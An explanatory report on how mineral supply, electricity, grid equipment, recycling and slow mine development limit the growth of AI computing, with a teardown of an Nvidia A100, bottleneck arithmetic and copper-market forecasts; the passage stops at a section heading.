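# Physical Limits on the Growth of AI Computing: Minerals, Power, Recycling and Local Opposition

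## The materials, power and sites that AI computing depends on

AI computing is the calculation that trains AI models and runs them for users. Most of it takes place on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Making an accelerator takes metals, very pure quartz, industrial gases and water. Running it takes electricity and cooling, and the data centre needs land and a permit. Could a lack of materials, power or permission to build slow the growth of AI computing?

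How much material and power the growth of AI computing needs depends partly on how much of that growth comes from extra hardware. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in computing used for training comes from larger numbers of chips, about 33% from longer training runs and about 27% from better chips. Better chips can provide more computing from the same supply of materials. More chips and longer runs need more hardware or more hours on it, and so more electricity.

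### From the mine to the data centre

The silicon in an accelerator comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. Smelters turn quartz into silicon metal. After further purification, wafer makers melt the silicon in a crucible, dip a seed crystal into it and slowly draw out a large ingot. The American Ceramic Society describes this technique, the Czochralski method, as the main industrial process for growing such ingots. The crucible is also made of quartz, but of a much purer grade, which Goodin (2026) defines in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* as having less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Wafer makers then slice the ingot into thin discs, typically 300 millimetres across, and polish them.

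A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer in hundreds of steps. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and shine ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, which works like a stencil. Developing the photoresist opens gaps in it, and the fab etches away the material under the gaps. Other machines implant substances that change the silicon's electrical properties, or polish the surface with a chemical slurry. The cycle repeats layer by layer, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring between them. These steps use up gases, chemicals and ultrapure water, and a handful of firms supply many of the materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major wafer suppliers, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products as suppliers of high-purity gases.

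Next, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies, tests them and joins the good ones to other parts. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Combining processor and memory in one unit is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS. In Nvidia's H100, for example, TSMC packages one processor with six memory stacks.

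The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack, and more metals come in along the way. The US Geological Survey (USGS) sorts them by component in *Key Minerals in Data Centers* (2025):

- boards and circuitry: copper, silver, gold, tin, tantalum, palladium and platinum
- heat sinks: aluminium and copper
- chips: silicon, gallium, germanium, indium and arsenic, among others
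- magnets and data storage: rare earths, boron and barite

The United States imports all of its gallium, germanium, indium, arsenic and tantalum, and a little under half of its copper.

By weight, most of the material is in the building. Allgood and Hulak, in *Metals at scale for AI at scale*, estimate that a data centre contains 60 to 75 tonnes of minerals per megawatt of capacity, mainly in the power and cooling equipment. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site (a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) would hold 60,000 to 75,000 tonnes. Such a site also needs transformers, a grid connection and official approval. According to Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), Singapore halted approvals for new data centres in 2019, and Dublin's grid operator froze new projects in 2022 except those that could generate their own power.

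After some years, the operator retires the servers, and they become e-waste or their parts and metals are reused. Microsoft and the drive maker Western Digital have run a pilot that recovers components, including rare-earth magnets.

Some links in this chain have many suppliers and others have one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares. A score of 10,000 means a single supplier, and US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and gallium production 9,804. The machines that print the most advanced chips all come from the Dutch company ASML, so that step scores 10,000. The mineral scores count countries, while the chip scores count firms, so China's 99% share of gallium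 output may belong to many competing producers. But once the Chinese government requires an export licence, buyers abroad need its approval whichever producer they choose.

### Reserves, resources and by-product metals

Discussions of scarce minerals often start from the amount left in the ground, where the terms "resource" and "reserves" can mislead people. The USGS (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material in or on the Earth's crust that someone could extract economically now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part that producers could extract economically at the time of the estimate, so they change with prices, technology and exploration as well as with mining.

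Dividing a mineral's reserves by annual production does not show when it will run out, because reserves can grow while mining continues. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970, enough for about 21 years at the average rate of mining since then. Miners have produced about 712 million tonnes since 1970, yet reserves in 2024 stood at 980 million tonnes, three and a half times the 1970 figure. At the 23 million tonnes that Akimitsu gives for mine output in 2025, those reserves would last about 43 years.

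Companies gain little from proving reserves far ahead, because they would be paying now to drill and sample ore that they will not sell for decades. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016), in *Mineral Resources*, report that most firms stop at about 20 or 30 years' worth, and that some large mines have had around 20 years of reserves left for more than a century. They compare using reserves to predict when a mineral will run out to predicting when a household will starve from the contents of its refrigerator. Multiplying reserves by some factor does not fix the method. The 1972 study *The Limits to Growth* did this in its simulations, and a mineral economics text from the environmental institute IIED finds the same basic flaw there.

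Meinert and colleagues also recall the bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich over whether the prices of five metals would be higher after ten years. Ehrlich, who expected scarcity, lost. Meinert and colleagues concede that he could have won the same bet in another decade, so it proves little about depletion. Their stronger evidence is that reserves have grown alongside production.

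That record is of little use for predicting the next few years. Meinert and colleagues accept that disasters or politics can interrupt supply at any time. Akimitsu adds that higher prices increase reserves much faster than output, because a new mine typically takes a decade or more to go from discovery to production. The amount of metal that mines and refineries can deliver each year matters most for AI computing over the next several years.

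By-product metals, which producers obtain while producing another metal, respond even less readily because their supply follows the main product's market more than their own price. Germanium, for example, comes largely from zinc ores. In 2016, the world produced about 7 grams of germanium and 51 grams of indium for each tonne of zinc, according to *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts*. At that ratio, an extra tonne of germanium would require about 143,000 extra tonnes of zinc, and no one would mine that much zinc just for the germanium. It is more practical to recover a larger fraction of the by-product from ore that plants already process, which requires new equipment but no new mine. Gallium, which refiners mostly recover while turning bauxite into alumina, has no official reserves figure. The metal is plentiful in bauxite, but the number of plants that extract it limits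 supply.

Output of a host metal can also depend somewhat on demand for its by-products. About 99% of cobalt comes from copper or nickel mines. In *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves*, Ryter, Bhuwalka and colleagues (2025) simulated the three metals together, mine by mine, and found that changes in cobalt demand could shift copper and nickel output. Earlier models excluded this effect by assumption. It is probably weaker for a metal like germanium, which brings in very little revenue compared with its host metal.

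### The scarcest input sets the limit

An accelerator without memory is useless, and so is a finished one without electricity. When inputs cannot stand in for each other, the scarcest one caps output. For each input, divide the supply that AI companies can obtain by the amount that one accelerator needs. The lowest result is the limit:

$$N = \min\left(\frac{S_1}{a_1}, \frac{S_2}{a_2}, \ldots, \frac{S_n}{a_n}\right)$$

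Here $N$ is the number of accelerators that can enter service, $S_i$ is the obtainable supply of input $i$, and $a_i$ is the amount of that input per accelerator. The following one-year figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Input | Obtainable supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 24 million | 2 | 12 million |
| Advanced packaging | 10 million units | 1 | 10 million |
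| HBM | 64 million stacks | 8 | 8 million |
| New power capacity | 9 GW | 1.5 kW | 6 million |

Power limits the total to 6 million accelerators, so doubling the supply of dies would not increase it. Raising new power capacity by two-thirds, from 9 to 15 GW, would provide enough power for 10 million accelerators, but memory would then limit the total to 8 million, only a third more than before. In practice, one shortage has similarly followed another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects a later shortage of HBM to last through at least the end of 2027.

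World supply matters less than how much of it AI companies can obtain, which depends on how much they already use. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. If dies ran short, AI companies could try to outbid phone and computer makers, but for HBM and packaging there were almost no other buyers to outbid.

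The amount of material needed per accelerator can also fall, so the rule is more reliable over months than over years. Akimitsu finds that manufacturers usually respond to scarcity by using less of a material and seldom by abandoning it. Rare-earth use per unit, for instance, is nearly 30% below its 2010 level. The rule concerns the number of accelerators, so better chips can still raise total computing even if that number doesn't grow.

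### Why a large price rise can matter so little

An input can be indispensable and still cost almost nothing relative to the product. Suppose it accounts for a fraction $s$ of the product's total cost, which is its cost share, and its price rises to $k$ times the old level. Set the old total cost at 1. Spending on the input goes from $s$ to $sk$, and spending on everything else stays at $1 - s$. The new total is $1 + s(k-1)$, so

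$$\text{proportional rise in cost} = s(k-1)$$

If an input makes up 0.1% of the cost of making a chip and its price rises tenfold, the chip's cost rises by 0.001 × 9, or 0.9%. A chip that cost $10,000 to make would then cost $10,090. The same tenfold rise in an input with a 30% share would add 270%. This calculation assumes that the manufacturer keeps using the same quantity of the input and that other prices stay the same. If the manufacturer can use less of the input, the cost rises by less.

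It also assumes that the input is still for sale. Akimitsu's main argument about chip minerals is that gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, and the danger is a cut-off that leaves manufacturers unable to buy it at any price. Electricity, by contrast, is the largest operating cost of running a model, though still a small share of the total cost once the hardware is included.

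An input's small share of costs today is a poor guide to the damage from a large loss of supply. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) explain why for whole economies in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. The usual approximation weights a shock to an industry by that industry's share of total sales, but a critical input's share grows when it becomes scarce. Their summary in the Society for Economic Dynamics' *Research Agenda* gives the example of oil or electricity, whose sales share would rise sharply after a bad shock, while the retailer Walmart's would probably fall. Allowing for such changes almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Because the whole economy used oil, the size of that correction does not carry over to gallium or helium, but the direction plausibly does where substitutes are hard to find.

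The small share of a chip's cost that goes on these materials also favours AI companies, because a chipmaker that would barely notice a tenfold price rise can outbid users for whom the same material is a major expense.

### Four effects of scarcity

A shortage can lead to higher prices, delays, diversion of supplies from other users or lost output. Delays, diversion and lost output directly reduce the computing available at a given time or change who has it. Higher prices do so only indirectly, for example when a company with a fixed budget buys fewer chips or drops a project.

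Construction delays are common. Allgood and Hulak report that large power transformers take two to three years to procure, up from weeks before 2020, and that finished data halls can stand idle for months for lack of grid equipment. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity that developers planned to build worldwide by 2030. A one-gigawatt site that opens six months late loses half a gigawatt-year of computing, but its capacity after opening is the same as if it had opened on time.

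With diversion, one user gets the input and another goes without. Van de Graaf writes that demand from data centres in northern Virginia has forced utilities to delay or cancel other connections. AI computing grew there, and other customers bore the shortage. Data centres can also be the ones that go without, if a government decides that households should get scarce water or power first.

Lost output means chips that are never made or data centres that are never built. If a missing gas stops a fab for a month and the fab already runs at full capacity, it cannot make up the lost wafers later. Loss can be hard to tell from delay while a shortage lasts, since a developer who cancels one site may build at another. In its newer outlook, the IEA judges that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth in data-centre electricity use less likely, but that investment in relieving them could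 allow higher growth after 2030, which looks more like delay than loss.

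## How much metal AI hardware uses compared with world output

An estimate of AI's metal use usually starts with a single device. Researchers take it apart and measure what is in it, or work from the manufacturer's parts list. They multiply the mass of each metal by the number of devices, add the metal in the building and power equipment, and divide the total by a year's world production:

$$\text{share of world output} = \frac{m \times n + B}{W}$$

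Here $m$ is the mass of the metal in one device, $n$ is the number of devices, $B$ is the mass of the metal in everything around them, and $W$ is a year's world output. Figures for $W$ are fairly good for the major metals. For AI hardware, the best measurement of $m$ covers a single Nvidia product, and $B$, which includes most of the copper, is a rough estimate.

### What an Nvidia A100 contains

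*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory analysis of the A100, an accelerator that Nvidia released in 2020, using broken cards that cloud companies supplied. An A100 weighs about 1.5 kilograms and consists of the processor and its memory, a circuit board, voltage regulators, a casing and a heatsink, which is a block of metal that carries heat away.

The team separated these parts and ground up all but the casing. They heated the fragments to 500°C for two hours to get rid of the plastic, ground them again and took samples of 1.2 grams. No single acid dissolves every metal well, so they used three different acid treatments. They then fed the solutions into an instrument that heats them to a plasma and measures the light that comes off. Each element emits its own wavelengths, and the brightness shows how much of it is present. The team found 32 elements,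 including these:

| Element | Grams per card |
|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 |
| Iron | 45.5 |
| Tin | 20.3 |
| Silicon | 13.4 |
| Nickel | 11.1 |
| Silver | 0.55 |
| Palladium | 0.20 |
| Platinum | 0.06 |
| Gold | 0.04 |

Copper makes up over 90% of the total, and about 95% of the copper is in the heatsink. The processor and memory together contain less than 4 grams of silicon.

The list does not include gallium, germanium, tantalum or the rare earths, although one of the acid treatments was meant to pick up gallium and tantalum. Small amounts could still be present, because the analysis left about 4% of the circuit board's mass and 7.6% of the voltage regulators' mass unidentified, though some of that is carbon and oxygen. But most of a data centre's gallium and rare earths are probably outside the accelerator, in optical links, power converters, fans and disk drives.

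The figures for copper and tin are more reliable than the figures for trace metals, which were measured from very small samples. For beryllium, the paper's text and table differ by a factor of a thousand, apparently because someone confused grams and kilograms. The analysis counts only the metal in the finished card and leaves out what miners, refiners and chipmakers lose.

Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) used the same teardown in *More than Carbon* to assess the card's environmental effects from mining to disposal. When they replaced the metal quantities in a standard database with measured ones, the estimate of mineral and metal depletion rose by about 33%, while the carbon estimate rose by less than 2%. Estimates for other accelerators that rely on databases alone could be wrong by a similar amount.

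Falk and colleagues also worked out how much metal goes into training a model. They divided the calculations needed to train OpenAI's GPT-4 by the number that one A100 card can perform in its working life. If the cards run at 35% of peak speed and last one year, training uses up 5,029 of them, containing about 7 tonnes of toxic elements. Copper, which the researchers count as toxic, accounts for about 6.9 of those tonnes.

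The calculation counts only the share of each card's life that GPT-4's training used. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, after which the cards could do other work. Manufacturers still had to make all 25,000 cards, which would contain about 34 tonnes of copper. The number of cards made matters more for questions about supply than the number that a training run wears out.

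### From one card to a year of sales

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the effects of making 174 models of Nvidia workstation card released between 2013 and 2024. They measured metal depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each metal by its rarity relative to antimony. Their model adds up three parts:

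$$D = d_{\text{GPU}} \times A + d_{\text{mem}} \times M + D_{\text{base}}$$

$D$ is the depletion from making one card, $A$ is the area of the processor and $M$ is the amount of memory. The two $d$ terms are the depletion per unit of processor area and per unit of memory. $D_{\text{base}}$ covers everything else, including the heatsink and circuit board.

In the model, depletion per card stays roughly level for the whole period. This is little evidence about whether newer cards contain more metal, because the model uses the A100's base value for every card, and the base makes up about 99.9% of the A100's total. For Nvidia's L4 card, the model's estimate is more than double that of a study for the French environment agency ADEME. Morand and colleagues acknowledge that the base should vary with a card's size and weight, which most of their data sources did not give.

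According to Morand and colleagues, Nvidia's sales of AI cards rose from around 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. For the year to September 2024, they estimate total resource depletion at 18.7 tonnes of antimony equivalent, with a range of 15.6 to 22.5. Dividing by the depletion per card gives about 3.1 million cards. If each contained as much copper as an A100, they would hold about 4,200 tonnes, or 0.02% of the roughly 23 million tonnes mined worldwide each year. The cards would contain only about 260 kilograms of actual antimony, so the 18.7 tonnes cannot be compared with antimony production.

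Each card runs in a server that also contains processors, memory, boards, fans and power supplies. Morand and colleagues judge that making the eight cards in a typical AI server does about as much environmental damage as making the rest of the server. If that also holds for metals, counting only the cards misses about half of the server's total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the computing behind the AI model Moshi, lists power supplies, GPUs and memory as the main sources of metal depletion from making the hardware.

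There is even less evidence on HBM. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) used X-rays to estimate that a stack is about 80% silicon, 10% copper, 3% tin and 0.2% gold. The researchers caution that the method cannot give reliable quantities, because the signal from metals deep inside the stack weakens on its way out. Multiplying the gold percentage by world HBM output would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the gold used.

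### Data centres' share of world demand

The IEA estimates mineral use for whole data centres instead of individual cards. Its best-known estimates, from its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, compare what new data centres will need in 2030 with total world demand in 2024. *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, from the investment research firm The Oregon Group, quotes the shares and two of the tonnages. The table lists them beside USGS figures for world output in 2024.

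| Mineral | World output in 2024 (tonnes) | New data centres' demand in 2030 (tonnes) | Share of 2024 world demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 23 million, from mines | 512,000 | 2% |
| Silicon | roughly 9 million, including ferrosilicon | 75,000 | 2% |
| Rare earths | 390,000, as oxides | not given | 3% |
| Gallium | 760, low purity | about 80 | 11% |

The gallium tonnage is calculated as 11% of the USGS output figure, though the IEA's own summary gives the share as up to 10% of today's supply.

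The shares depend on what counts as world supply. For silicon, 75,000 tonnes is less than 1% of the USGS total, because most of that total is ferrosilicon, an alloy used mainly in steel and cast iron. The IEA's 2% implies a total of about 3.75 million tonnes, which is closer to world output of silicon metal. The USGS copper figure covers mined metal, while the IEA's covers refined metal, including some from scrap.

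The quoted mineral figures have no scenario label, and the copper figure may assume faster data-centre growth than the Base Case, the main projection in *Energy and AI*. The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* reports an IEA range of 250,000 to 550,000 tonnes of copper a year for AI data centres by 2030. The table's 512,000 tonnes is near the top of that range. The low end would be about 1% of the 27 million tonnes of refined copper the world used in 2024.

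These shares overstate AI's use of metal because they cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. They also divide demand in 2030 by the size of the market in 2024, and most of these markets are growing. On the other hand, the IEA made these estimates in early 2025, and AI companies have since expanded their building plans.

### A worked example: 1 GW and 100 GW

Suppose a data centre has 1 GW of power and all of it goes to A100 cards, each drawing its rated maximum of 400 watts. The number of cards is

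$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ W}}{400 \text{ W}} = 2.5 \text{ million}$$

This count is too high for a real site, because cooling, networking and other server parts also use power, but it gives an upper limit for the metal in the cards. They would contain at most 3,435 tonnes of copper, at 1.374 kilograms per card, and 500 kilograms of palladium, at 0.2 grams per card. The USGS estimates that world mine output of palladium was about 190 tonnes in 2024.

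The rest of the site contains much more copper, in cables, busbars, transformers and cooling equipment. If builders add 20 GW of capacity in 2030, a round number assumed for simplicity, the IEA's 512,000 tonnes gives an estimate of 25,600 tonnes per gigawatt. That fits with Allgood and Hulak's estimate of 60,000 to 75,000 tonnes of all minerals per gigawatt.

| | In 1 GW (tonnes) | Share of a year's world output | In 100 GW (tonnes) | Share of a year's world output |
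|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, cards only | 3,435 | 0.015% | 343,500 | 1.5% |
| Copper, whole data centre | 25,600 | 0.11% | 2.56 million | 11% |
| Palladium, cards only | 0.5 | 0.26% | 50 | 26% |

Building 100 GW of AI computing over five years, since nobody will build it in one, would take about 2.2% of world copper output and 5.3% of world palladium output each year. The extra copper demand would be noticeable because copper supply and demand are usually close. But over five years, other buyers could give up much more copper than that, or mines could add much more, though mines are slow to open.

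Palladium's share of annual mine output is surprisingly larger than that of gold, which seems the more obvious rare metal to worry about. The same cards would hold only about 107 kilograms of gold per gigawatt, or 0.003% of annual mine output. The palladium figure comes from a trace measurement on one older product, so it is more useful as a reason to test newer accelerators than as a forecast. At $50 a gram, the palladium in an A100 would cost $10, while the card itself cost about $10,000 in 2023, so AI companies could probably outbid carmakers, which use most of the world's palladium in catalytic converters.

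Newer accelerators draw more power than the A100, so a gigawatt can power fewer of them, but each needs more cooling. It isn't clear whether the amount of metal in the accelerators per gigawatt has risen or fallen as a result.

### Why the estimates differ

The two copper figures in the worked example describe the same gigawatt but differ by a factor of more than seven. Counting only the processor and memory chips would give a far smaller figure. In an A100 these contain about 0.08 grams of copper, which comes to 0.2 tonnes per gigawatt, compared with 25,600 tonnes for the whole site. Depending on which parts are included, a defensible figure can support the claim that AI uses hardly any metal or a great deal.

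An estimate can also include the devices people use to reach an AI service. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) cites a study by Adrien Berthelot and co-authors of a web-based generative AI service. Running the service for a year required as much mineral and metal as making 5,659 smartphones, almost all of it for users' own devices and web servers. This figure is a poor guide to the supplies that AI companies need, since most users would own a phone or computer anyway, though it may be a fair account of the service's footprint.

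Estimates also differ in how they add metals together. By mass, copper and other bulk materials far outweigh everything else. Weighting by rarity gives more importance to parts with precious metals. The A100's circuit board holds 5% of the card's copper, but in Falk and colleagues' assessment it causes about 14% of the metal depletion, largely because of its gold. The heatsink still causes 80%. Comparing each metal with its own market is a better way to judge which is most likely to run short, since neither measure shows that.

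### Small shares and supply risk

A metal's supply can be at high risk even if AI uses very little of it. In its 2026 outlook for critical minerals, the IEA ranks materials by how concentrated their mining and refining are, whether buyers have substitutes or other sources, and how much strategic industries depend on them. Gallium, magnet rare earths and germanium score among the highest. The ranking does not include a buyer's share of demand, and a company that needs 0.1% of the world's germanium is as exposed to a cut-off as one that needs 10%. Once some supply is available, however, the smaller buyer has an advantage because it needs to secure much less.

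World output can also overstate how much metal chipmakers can use. The USGS figure of 760 tonnes of gallium is for low-purity metal, which needs further refining before it is fit for semiconductors. The IEA reports that refining gallium to ultra-high purity relies on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers. A breakdown at that stage could leave chipmakers short even if total gallium output stayed the same.

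The risk with copper comes mainly from other buyers. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* points out that electric vehicles and renewable energy need many of the same minerals as AI hardware. The IEA expects a copper deficit by 2035 unless more mines open, and data-centre builders would pay the resulting higher prices even if their own demand stayed small. Copper accounts for about 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA, so if the copper price tripled, that equipment would become 20–30% more expensive, a small increase compared with the cost of the accelerators.

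Gallium is a harder case because data centres' share is large and supply responds slowly to price. If their demand reaches 80 tonnes in 2030, either other users will have to give up about a tenth of today's supply or refiners will have to extract more. China refines nearly all gallium, so most of the plants that could quickly extract more are there.

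## Copper supply and the slow opening of mines

Data centres buy far more copper than gallium, but only a small share of the copper market, which is about 28 million tonnes a year. Many countries mine copper, so no single government can easily cut off the supply. A general shortage is more likely, and it could last for years because new mines are slow to open.

### Where data centres use copper

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that a site for training AI models contains about 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt. In China the figure is 47, because operators there often install a backup for every piece of power equipment. Both are much higher than the 25.6 tonnes in the worked example above, partly because S&P Global counts backup equipment.

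The servers hold only 2 to 7 of those tonnes, and most of the rest is in the power and cooling equipment. Switching from air to liquid cooling probably saves little copper, since the cold plates that draw heat from the chips are copper too. Replacing the copper cables between racks with optical fibre saves 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt.

The power supply outside the site also needs copper. Overhead high-voltage lines are mostly aluminium, but underground cables, large transformers, wind turbines and solar farms use a lot of copper. S&P Global expects that by 2040 power plants and grids will use about 1 million tonnes a year to supply data centres. It forecasts that total copper demand from data centres will rise from 1.1 million tonnes in 2025 to 2.5 million in 2040, an increase equal to about a tenth of the growth in world demand.

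Mining.com's *AI data centers to worsen copper shortage* reports a much lower forecast from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm. It expects data centres to use an average of 400,000 tonnes of copper a year over the next decade, with a peak of 572,000 in 2028. S&P Global's forecast may be higher largely because it includes power plants and grids. Google and mining companies including Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan supported S&P Global's study, though S&P Global describes the analysis as independent.

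### How the market responds to rising demand

When buyers want more copper than producers can deliver, the price rises. A higher price brings in more scrap within months but takes years to change which materials manufacturers use or how much copper miners dig.

Recyclers recover about half of the copper in discarded products, and higher prices make it worth collecting more. But copper wiring stays in a building until someone renovates or demolishes it. S&P Global expects the copper supply from discarded products to rise from 4 million tonnes a year to 10 million by 2040, with most of the increase coming after this decade.

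Aluminium is the main substitute for copper in wiring. It conducts electricity about 60% as well, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.67 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. But aluminium is only about 30% as dense, so the thicker cable weighs about half as much. In late December 2025, aluminium cost $2,955 a tonne (Business Recorder, 2025) and copper about $12,160 (Mining.com, *Copper poised for best year since 2009 after December surge*). Copper therefore cost 4.1 times as much per tonne, and the metal in a copper cable cost about eight times as much as the metal in an equivalent aluminium one.

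The copper industry has traditionally expected buyers to start switching to aluminium when copper's price reaches 3.5 to 4 times aluminium's. Even at 3.5 times, the metal in an aluminium cable costs only a seventh as much as the metal in an equivalent copper one, so anyone who could easily switch has had good reason to do so for years. This fits S&P Global's view that most of the feasible substitution has already happened. AI data halls have little room for the thicker cables that aluminium requires, and copper also carries heat away better. The remaining opportunities for substitution are mainly in air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and buildings, but the copper those industries save is available to data centres.

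Miners can also expand existing mines. Expansions account for 48% of the potential new supply in S&P Global's list of projects and are usually less risky than new mines, but they are getting more expensive. Mining.com's *Acid test* (2026), an article on the IEA's latest outlook for critical minerals, reports that average ore grades have fallen by 40% since 1991, so miners must dig and process more rock for each tonne of metal. The capital cost of expansions has risen by 65% since 2020. S&P Global expects that, without further investment, annual output from today's mines will fall by about 7 million tonnes by 2040.

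Companies need a copper price high enough to repay the cost of building a new mine. S&P Global calculates that about 60% of planned projects would earn a 15% annual return at the 2025 average price of $9,500 a tonne. Copper has since traded above $14,000, so more of them should now be profitable, but a mine still needs a permit however high the price is.

### How long a new mine takes

Most published estimates of the time from discovery to production come from S&P Global's database of mines. Manalo (2023), an S&P Global analyst, studied 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. They took 15.7 years on average, with a range of 6 to 32. The copper mines averaged about 14 years. Manalo's later update, *From 6 years to 18 years* (2025), gives an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024.

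The average lead time depends heavily on which mines are in the sample. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) reports 14 years for 203 operating mines but nearly 30 for 29 projects that have not opened yet, and describes the second figure as five times the lead time of the 1990s. That comparison exaggerates the increase because the study includes only deposits discovered in 1990 or later. Any of them that opened by 1999 took nine years at most, so the 1990s figure leaves out mines that opened in that decade after a longer wait.

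Estimates for the United States vary even more. The three American mines in the 2023 sample took 13 years on average. S&P Global (2024) put the American average at almost 29 years, but that figure includes projects that have not started production. Creamer Media's *US mine development timeline second longest in world, S&P Global says* (2024) notes that the National Mining Association, an American industry group, paid for part of the study. The study found that mines in Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) took only about 10 to 15 years.

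*Copper in the Age of AI* reports that opening a copper mine takes an average of 17 years. Exploration, studies and litigation take 12.2 years, the decision to build takes 2.6, and construction takes 2.3. A company that already has a thoroughly studied deposit could therefore start producing copper in about five years. Supply in the early 2030s depends more on the number of projects at that stage than on the 17-year average. A deposit discovered in 2027 will probably produce nothing before 2040.

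### What a forecast deficit means

Several organisations expect demand for copper to outgrow supply:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | 2035 | 6 million tonnes |
| IEA | 2035 | 25% of the mined copper needed |
| S&P Global | 2040 | 10 million tonnes |
| BloombergNEF | 2050 | 19 million tonnes |

The 2050 figure comes from BloombergNEF (2025), which also puts the start of a lasting deficit in 2025. S&P Global's gap is the difference between 42 million tonnes of demand in 2040 and 32 million tonnes of supply (22 million from mines and 10 million from scrap). To estimate mine supply, S&P Global adds planned projects to existing mines and multiplies each project's output by a rough probability. It uses 90–100% for projects that owners have committed to build, 65% for probable ones and 40% for possible ones.

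A gap of this kind is planned demand minus planned supply, before prices adjust. Actual use can exceed supply only by drawing down stocks. If the forecasters are right about everything else, the price will rise until some buyers use less and some producers deliver more.

The size of the rise depends on how strongly each side responds. Let $D$ and $S$ be demand and supply at the forecaster's assumed price $p_0$. Let $e_D$ be the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and $e_S$ the percentage by which supply grows. If those responses stay constant, the price $p$ that closes the gap is

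$$\frac{p}{p_0} = \left(\frac{D}{S}\right)^{1/(e_D + e_S)}$$

The IEA forecasts that requirements for mined copper in 2035 will exceed planned supply by a third, so $D/S$ is 1.33. If the two responses add up to 1, a price rise of 33% closes the gap. If they add up to 0.5, the price has to rise by 78%, and if they add up to only 0.25, it has to more than triple. These response figures are invented, but responses are generally weaker over one year than over ten, so a sudden gap raises the price much more than one that miners and manufacturers have years to prepare for.

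Copper's record supports the view that such gaps eventually close. Annual mine output has grown by about 7 million tonnes since 2010. The gap the IEA forecasts for 2035 shrank from 30% to 25% in one year as projects advanced, mainly in the DRC and Zambia. Copper-focused companies also increased their investment by 8% in 2025, while total investment in critical minerals fell.

But the market has been slow to respond over the past two years. World copper mine output fell by nearly 1% in the first half of 2026 despite very high prices, according to Prokerala's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026).

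### Why copper prices rose in 2025 and 2026

The price of copper rose by 42% in 2025 (Business Recorder, *Copper retreats at year-end after 2025's record rally*, 2025) and kept rising. On 8 September 2026, it reached a record $14,779 a tonne on the London Metal Exchange (Mining Weekly, *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data, tariff clarity*, 2026). On 21 October, it was $14,456 (EconoTimes, *Copper Rises 0.58% in London as Softer Dollar Supports Prices*, 2026).

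These prices are weaker evidence of a world shortage than they appear. Traders expected the United States to tax imports of refined copper, so they shipped large amounts there in advance. By June 2026, American warehouses held half a million tonnes (Hotter, 2026, *US copper build-up intensifies on tariff risk*). That left less metal for buyers elsewhere, even though world stocks remained fairly high. At 39 tonnes per megawatt, the American stockpile would be enough for nearly 13 GW of AI training sites.

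The International Copper Study Group estimated a world surplus of 122,000 tonnes for the first ten months of 2025, according to Business Recorder, but the IEA concludes that mine disruptions pushed the refined market into deficit in 2025. Both could be right if the balance worsened late in the year. Mining.com's *New York copper price surges again, Shanghai sets record* reports that Goldman Sachs expected a surplus in 2026 as well, with prices of $10,000 to $11,000. The actual price has been far higher, so even forecasts for the next year can be badly wrong.

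### Accidents, protests and lawsuits at mines

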